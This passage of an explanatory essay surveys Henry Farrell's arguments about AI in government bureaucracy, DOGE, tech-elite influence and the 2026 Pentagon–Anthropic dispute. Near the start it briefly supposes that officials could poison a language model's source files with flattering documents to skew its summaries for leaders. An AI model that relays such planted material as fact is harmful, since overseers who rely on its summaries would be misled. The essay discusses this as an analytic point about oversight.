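AI would also not necessarily give leaders a clear view of their subordinates. Senior Chinese officials could not see what was happening in the provinces, so they rewarded local leaders for economic growth, and the local leaders learned to manipulate the growth figures. If Beijing relied on a language model's summaries instead, officials whose careers were at stake could fill the model's source files with flattering documents. Beijing might still benefit on balance, but nobody can tell without knowing who controls the files and who checks them.

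The deepest objection concerns goals. Herbert Simon and his co-authors described how the Work Projects Administration, a New Deal agency, had to choose between spending money in the way that would best revive the economy and in the way that would help the unemployed soonest. A computer can maximise a weighted sum of the two, but somebody has to choose the weights first, and people disagree about them. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Ben Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off." Officials at every level face such choices, so a leader cannot settle them all in advance by giving clear orders.

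Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, argued in 1965 that offices achieve much of their coordination by adjusting to one another, and that central direction is only the most visible part. A local official may also know that a rule makes no sense in her district. Letting her depart from it risks error and favouritism, but a machine that followed the rule perfectly would apply it even where it makes no sense.

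Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI could help. They think language models could translate between the jargons of the armed services, which cause confusion, and bring together records that now sit unread in separate field offices. Even here they expect some loss, because services that do different things sometimes have good reason to use different words.

Farrell says this also separates DOGE from other reformers who complain about bureaucracy in similar language. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded Code for America and helped to found the United States Digital Service, is a prominent example. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government*, she blamed the government's failures on outdated processes and bad incentives, and discussed how to change them without DOGE's chaos. Farrell says such reformers want to give officials more freedom to solve obvious problems and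 respond to the public, while DOGE's supporters want officials to respond to the president. DOGE's treatment of technologists already in government fits this distinction. Techdirt's *Musk Fires The People Actually Doing What DOGE Pretends To Do* (2025) reported that DOGE fired all of 18F, a team that had been improving the government's digital services.

### The case for artificial bureaucrats

The most careful version of the view that Farrell and Shalizi attack is *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), which Hammond wrote with Seb Krier and the public administration scholar Justin Bullock. The paper starts from the idea that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state strong enough to crush society and one too weak to govern it, and argues that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

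They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. Such a system would be cheaper than officials and work at a far larger scale, so they conclude that good government would by default mean giving it most administrative decisions. They imagine either a single vast system that does all of an agency's work, copying itself as needed, or separate AI agents that fill the posts people hold now. Human officials would supervise and keep tasks such as delicate diplomacy.

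Their strongest example is taxation. The Internal Revenue Service uses a simple automated program to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, because those returns are easy to check by rule. As a result, Black single mothers face a disproportionate number of audits. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and analyze the complicated returns of the rich, which the present software cannot handle. The example is a good answer to anyone who compares AI with an attentive human official, since many citizens never deal with such an official.

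Bullock and colleagues warn that AGI could make surveillance cheap and lead to punishment for every minor offence that officers now overlook. Its reasoning might be impossible to inspect, and a flaw in one widely used model could harm people through many agencies at once. They think control could pass to very few people, which they call incompatible with the institutions of a free society. They ask for human oversight, privacy technology and deliberate limits on central control. Their argument doesn't support firing staff before the machines work, and Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that it is "less ideologically loaded" than DOGE's.

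Farrell and Shalizi mainly disagree with Bullock and colleagues about judgement. Bullock and colleagues think AI agents could weigh options using objective factors and dispassionate reasoning. Farrell and Shalizi reply that there is no objective scale for weighing conflicting public goals. They are right, but human officials have no such scale either. Officials settle for a tolerable option, and a sufficiently capable machine might do that at least as well. The objection does show that no machine's answer can be called simply the correct one, so somebody still needs the authority to choose and has to answer for the choice.

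### Late 2026

The date in the forecast that Farrell heard has now arrived. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. That length was about an hour on METR's largely software-based tasks in March 2025, while DOGE was cutting staff, and METR has found that it doubles within months.

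AGI has not arrived, so the forecast was too early, but with progress that fast it was not absurd, and AGI may not be far off. The timing still counts heavily against DOGE, because agencies lost experienced people when the best models could manage about an hour of software work, and had to manage without them in the meantime. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, September 2025) found few successful examples of automation. *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (Brookings, 2026) suggests that DOGE may even have slowed the spread of AI in government by presenting it to employees as a means of cutting their jobs.

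More capable models would weaken some of Farrell and Shalizi's own doubts. They cited research suggesting that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, and that larger models would not readily fix this. METR's trend is already evidence against this, because a model that became incoherent would not finish ever longer tasks. Farrell and Shalizi also argued that any statistical model achieves good average performance by handling rare cases worse, and so will miss the unusual claimant whom a good caseworker would notice. That may still be true, and METR's software tasks do not test it, but a system that recognised unusual cases as reliably as caseworkers do would refute it for practical purposes.

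The argument about goals would still hold if AI improved. A very capable system could have predicted how many jobs each Work Projects Administration plan would create, and when, but it could not have discovered how many jobs next year were worth one job that winter. If it had proposed a number, someone would still have had to decide whether to accept it.

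## How does Farrell think a few firms and investors shape AI and its governance?

Long before an agency installs an AI system, somebody has decided what to build and whom it should serve. Farrell thinks a few founders, investors and companies have far too much say in these decisions. In his view, their ideas about technology are taken more seriously than other people's. Some of them own the platforms on which citizens learn what other citizens think, and their interests have become hard to separate from those of the American government.

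### Whose ideas get a hearing

Farrell explained how ideas about technology spread when he defended *Power and Progress* (2023), a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They argue that new technology can enrich a narrow elite or benefit nearly everyone, depending on how people choose to use it. In one example from MIT's summary of the book, nobles in medieval Europe took the wealth that better farming produced and spent it on cathedrals while peasants stayed close to starvation. Acemoglu and Johnson think technology industry leaders now have a large advantage in persuading the public which uses to choose, and they consider that advantage a form of power.

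The economics blogger Noah Smith disliked the book. In his 2024 *Book review*, he objected to this definition of power and said he could not see why success in a peaceful debate belonged in the same category as slavery and feudalism. Farrell (2024), in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon*, replied that Smith had missed the main argument. Acemoglu and Johnson think some people are systematically more likely to be heard, not that technologists won because they happened to write well. Rich people can pay politicians and journalists. They also know officials, and those who used to be their colleagues pay attention when asked to see things a certain way. Success also attracts imitators. Farrell says he has often watched people in Silicon Valley fawn over a famous founder's idiotic ideas.

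Influence then brings more wealth, which brings more influence. Technology strengthens this loop, since people who profit from today's systems have more money and prestige with which to argue about tomorrow's. Farrell therefore rejects the familiar advice to let innovation proceed and compensate the losers afterwards, because by the time the losers ask for compensation, the winners are in a better position to refuse. He endorses the book's account, except for Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that optimists dominate the debate about technology. He thinks optimists and pessimists reinforce each other's errors.

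His best evidence comes from a study of American judges by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu. Right-wing foundations had paid for the judges to stay at pleasant resorts, where Milton Friedman and like-minded economists argued for free markets and against regulation. The researchers, who used public-records requests to a university to help trace the effects, found that the judges' later decisions changed measurably, as did those of other judges who worked with them. The study shows that money can change important decisions through persuasion, without threats. Measuring how much investors have influenced AI policy would require a similar record of who heard what from whom, which Farrell does not have.

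### Is persuasion power?

After Smith republished his review in 2026, Farrell reposted most of his criticism under a ruder title. Smith answered him that August in *The poverty of anti-tech thought*.

Smith argues that power, in ordinary speech, is the ability to make people do what they do not want to do, by threatening them or by giving orders from a position of authority. Persuading someone requires neither. Smith says he has to work hard at his newsletter because he has no power. If he had any, he could take his readers' money instead of offering them something they value enough to buy.

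Smith also thinks this definition of power is circular. If he is powerful because people accept his arguments, and people accept his arguments because he is powerful, the word explains nothing. No evidence could disprove the theory, since anyone who ever persuaded anybody would count as powerful. Smith denies that he misread the book, and quotes a passage in which Acemoglu and Johnson write that simple ideas with a ring of truth spread more easily and that luck plays a considerable part. An unknown writer with one good idea would therefore count as powerful. Smith suspects that they stretched the word to make the popularity of technology companies look illegitimate.

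Smith attributes that popularity to people liking the products. Steve Jobs needed no argument beyond the iPhone, and Jeff Bezos needed none beyond Amazon. In Smith's words, "It wasn't the marketplace of ideas; it was just the marketplace." He also doesn't think just anyone could have built these companies. He considers Musk cruel and selfish, but points out that General Motors and Ford struggled for decades to make commercially viable electric cars, and that SpaceX has launched more than China and NASA put together. Smith wants the country to use such people's talents while stopping them from subverting the national interest.

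Farrell addressed part of this in 2024. Smith has a large readership, so on average he will change more minds than a stranger arguing with him on social media. There are exceptions, but Farrell finds it absurd to suppose that the two have equal influence, and he calls the difference power. He grants that it is very hard to prove that influence caused a particular decision, but this is a problem of measurement and does not mean the influence isn't real.

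This answers Smith's charge of circularity as it applies to Farrell. A researcher can count people's followers, money or contacts before an argument begins, then check whether those with more of them win more often. They might not, so the claim is testable. The charge is stronger against Acemoglu and Johnson. They write that when two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it, and that wording implies that whoever gets the bread must have had the power.

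Farrell and Smith disagree less than their tone suggests. Smith agrees that rich people can broadcast their ideas more loudly, and he thinks it reasonable to worry that they will use money to subvert democracy. He can imagine a "snowball effect" in which they trick society into making them richer and spend some of the gains on doing it again. This is close to the loop Farrell describes. Smith also admits he has never thought systematically about surveillance, which Farrell had stressed, though he notes that only three pages of the book cover digital surveillance.

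They still disagree about how much of the industry's influence came from good products and how much from unequal reach. Smith is right that propaganda does not explain the iPhone's success. But the phone's appeal explains how Apple became rich, and Farrell objects to what companies do once they are rich. In early 2024, for example, Amazon argued in a legal filing that the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces labour rights, was unconstitutional. People can like Amazon and shop there without endorsing that argument.

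Smith expects events to prove Farrell wrong. He writes that popular fear of AI and data centres is producing a backlash that no amount of industry money will stop, and that the government will probably partly nationalise the big AI companies. If he is right, the elite has less influence over the debate than Farrell supposes. Farrell could reply that he expected elites to prevail only where no strong force opposed them, and that a mass backlash is such a force. But unless he says in advance how much opposition is enough to defeat elites, no result could count against his theory.

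Smith also mocks Farrell for relying on Robert Reich, the former labor secretary, for the claim that many key people in Silicon Valley find democracy unappealing. Farrell wrote "Rob Reich" without identifying him further, and very probably meant the Stanford political theorist who writes about technology and democracy. If so, Smith's attack on Robert Reich's economics is irrelevant, but Farrell still gives no evidence for the claim except Reich's name.

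### Platforms and publics

The owner of a social media platform can affect politics without persuading anybody. People cannot directly see what millions of others think, so they judge from votes, opinion polls and, increasingly, their feeds. In a podcast with Max Read and John Ganz in February 2025, Farrell argued that the technologies people use to see the public also shape how they understand it. Two months later, in "Reining in Our Tech God-Emperors", he asked what happens to politics when the people's voice blurs with the voices of men such as Musk.

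Suppose Musk has his platform, X, amplify his own posts and those of people he likes. Users who disagree may conclude they are in a minority and keep quiet, as may have happened in the investors' group chats. Politicians who look at X to learn what voters want may then follow views that most voters do not hold.

Owning a platform gives only limited power over public opinion. Musk owned X throughout the time when, as Smith notes, he was the most unpopular public figure in the country. But people can dislike an owner and still treat his platform as a guide to what other people believe. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing X users' guesses about public opinion with poll results.

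### Companies and the national interest

Men like Musk also deal with the government as contractors and advisers, and Musk himself was temporarily an official. In July 2025 Farrell told Krugman that company interests and the national interest were blending together.

He and Newman had just published "The Enshittification of American Power" in Wired. The writer Cory Doctorow coined "enshittification" for a cycle in which an online platform treats its users well until they depend on it and then exploits them. Farrell and Newman think the United States is doing this to countries that rely on its payment systems and technology. A dominant country can maintain an economic order that benefits everyone, even if it benefits the most itself, or it can take as much as possible while others still depend on it. Farrell compared the second option to an episode of *The Sopranos* in which gangsters take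 over a friend's shop, order everything they can on credit and expect to be gone before the trouble starts.

Government strategy and AI companies' ambitions were already closely aligned under Biden. Farrell said that some of Biden's officials expected AGI very soon and hoped to deny China advanced chips until the United States had built it. They expected the American lead to sustain itself after that. This plan depended on American AI companies succeeding.

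This closeness harms the companies. In "The Brewing Transatlantic Tech War", an April 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman warned firms such as Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI that Silicon Valley had become entangled in geopolitics and lost. If a European government cannot distinguish an American company from the American state, it has a reason to avoid depending on either.

"Blending" is a vague word, though, and it leaves open who prevails when a company and the government want different things.

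### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over how the military could use them. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. It would not let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being allowed any lawful use. The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it wants.

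The Pentagon formally applied the label on 4 March. Rosen (2026), an Oxford specialist in technology policy, called the move unprecedented against an American company. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said the label applied only when customers used Claude as a direct part of military contracts. But Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*.

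Farrell wrote *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?* while the label was still a threat. He described one theory of the period in which the interests of the Trump administration and part of the tech elite have fused, and another in which the tensions between them may be impossible to resolve. He emphasised the tensions, a change from what he had told Krugman.

Farrell starts from Marion Fourcade's work on data. Governments once had more and better data than companies, but companies now hold far more data and the best tools for using it. Agencies have also contracted out so many tasks that they struggle to do basic work without private help. Farrell thinks this undermines the theory that the president has complete control of the executive branch, because a president who depends on contractors is exposed to what they want. If the administration hopes to remake government from the top, it has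 to keep its suppliers obedient, which he thinks explains much of its discomfort with Anthropic.

It tries to do so with threats. The sociologist Alondra Nelson calls Trump's approach to AI "hyper-regulation" rather than deregulation, meaning that officials act at their own discretion instead of through a deliberative process. The political scientist Nikhil Kalyanpur says that billionaires in increasingly authoritarian countries come to depend on the ruler's whims. Farrell concludes that Musk and Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, ought to worry, because their companies also do work that the government cannot easily do without. Trump or a Democratic successor could turn on them. During the war in Ukraine, a senior Pentagon official had to plead with Musk not to cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service. An administration with a recent precedent for compelling suppliers might instead dictate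 terms.

In early March, on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2026), Farrell said he knew of no earlier case in which the United States had gone so far in using its tools for coercing foreign companies against one of its own. He predicted that technology companies would become warier of defence work. He thought that if the Pentagon won, allies would start to see American technology companies much as Americans see Chinese ones. Mike Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said on the same programme that the dispute was mainly about personality and politics, since there was no publicly known government request that Anthropic would have refused. The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI supports him, because, according to the R Street Institute, OpenAI announced it with the same two restrictions that Anthropic had wanted. On a Brookings podcast, Valerie Wirtschafter likewise thought the White House associated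 Anthropic with Biden. Farrell partly agreed, but added that the two sides were fighting over who should be in charge of the world.

His prediction about foreign customers soon looked plausible. In June, after the administration forced Anthropic to cut off access to one of its most advanced models, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies might decide not to build on American AI. This was also a forecast, not evidence that customers had left.

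Courts have so far divided over the Pentagon's efforts to exclude Anthropic. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting on 27 August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that the judge, who sits in California, found it to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, made under a different rule. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the vote was two to one, and that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks. Two judges therefore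 accepted the danger Farrell had described, that a state might depend on a supplier that makes its own decisions, as grounds for excluding the supplier.

The dispute shows that AI companies and the state have not simply become one. But Anthropic never belonged to Trump's circle, so its treatment also fits the narrower claim that the administration has merged with its favourites and attacks the rest. Musk's AI company, xAI, had already agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon, and Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, noted that industry leaders stayed silent. Farrell's newer view would be confirmed only if the administration turned on Musk or Karp.

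### How concentrated is AI?

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers, though only a few. In their work on AI as a social technology, Farrell and Shalizi claim that if small, cheap models become good enough for most purposes, the political economy of AI will be less centralised. A company can set its own terms when nobody else can afford to train or run a comparable model. But a hospital that runs a decent model on its own machines does not have to accept those terms, and no outside company can cut off its access.

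One case from 2025 partly meets the condition. Farrell told Krugman that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was nearly as capable as the best American models. DeepSeek had released it for anyone to download, so an organisation with suitable hardware could run it without buying access from an American company.

But a downloadable model can still be large and expensive. Many organisations would have to rent the hardware to run a large one, perhaps from the same companies they hoped to escape. Somebody also has to pay for training, and a company that gives away one model may keep the next for itself. A model slightly behind the best is good enough for drafting letters, but relying on one could be a serious disadvantage when defending a network against attackers with newer models. R1 showed that a company outside the leading American laboratories could come close to them,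 but it did not show that control over computing power was spreading.

### What Farrell would do about it

Farrell's general remedy, like Acemoglu and Johnson's, is more democracy and more countervailing power, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's term for forces that can check the power of big business. If Amazon's delivery drivers had a union, for example, they could bargain over the algorithms that monitor them. Farrell also thinks democracy makes for better decisions, because people with different interests notice different problems. He admits democracy is slow and full of conflict, but he wants the people affected to have a say in choices that may be hard to reverse.

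Alex SL, a commenter on Crooked Timber, points out that if wealth already buys influence, the wealthy will use that influence to block more equality and democracy. Farrell acknowledges part of the problem when he says that decades of effort to persuade judges have made it much harder to build unions. He does not explain how workers or voters could overcome this, and he finds the final chapter of *Power and Progress* unsatisfying too.

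In an October 2025 New York Times essay, "How Civil Society Can Beat Trumpism", Farrell argued that aspiring authoritarians win by dividing civil society and rewarding their friends. By that logic, organisations should defend one another, but AI companies mostly failed to defend Anthropic. On ChinaTalk he said that American technology companies needed to push back and secure a clear zone of autonomy if they wanted to keep foreigners' trust. Such autonomy would protect them from the president but would not make them answer to the public.

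Farrell has also called for public support for social science on AI, in "The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart", which he published with Gopnik and Evans in the New York Times in September 2026. In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) explained that AI laboratories increasingly shape academic research. He thought a quarrel in mathematics showed how this could turn predatory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had used millions of dollars' worth of computing to overtake an outside mathematician on a major problem, and then offered him help and credit. When the mathematician threatened to go public, Bubeck reportedly asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck says he had proposed working together to make something good. Public money would let more scholars study AI without depending on a laboratory's goodwill, although their findings would restrain a company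 only if someone with authority acted on them.

Farrell offers no remedy for the entanglement of companies and the state. He expects men like Musk either to become dependent on the president's favour or to face a later administration with new powers to break their hold on government. He writes that each outcome "would be its own kind of cage". He recognises that a Democratic president could use such powers to undo corruption, but he does not want Trump to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. He does not say how a government could free itself from a handful of suppliers without acquiring powers he would be afraid to see Trump use.
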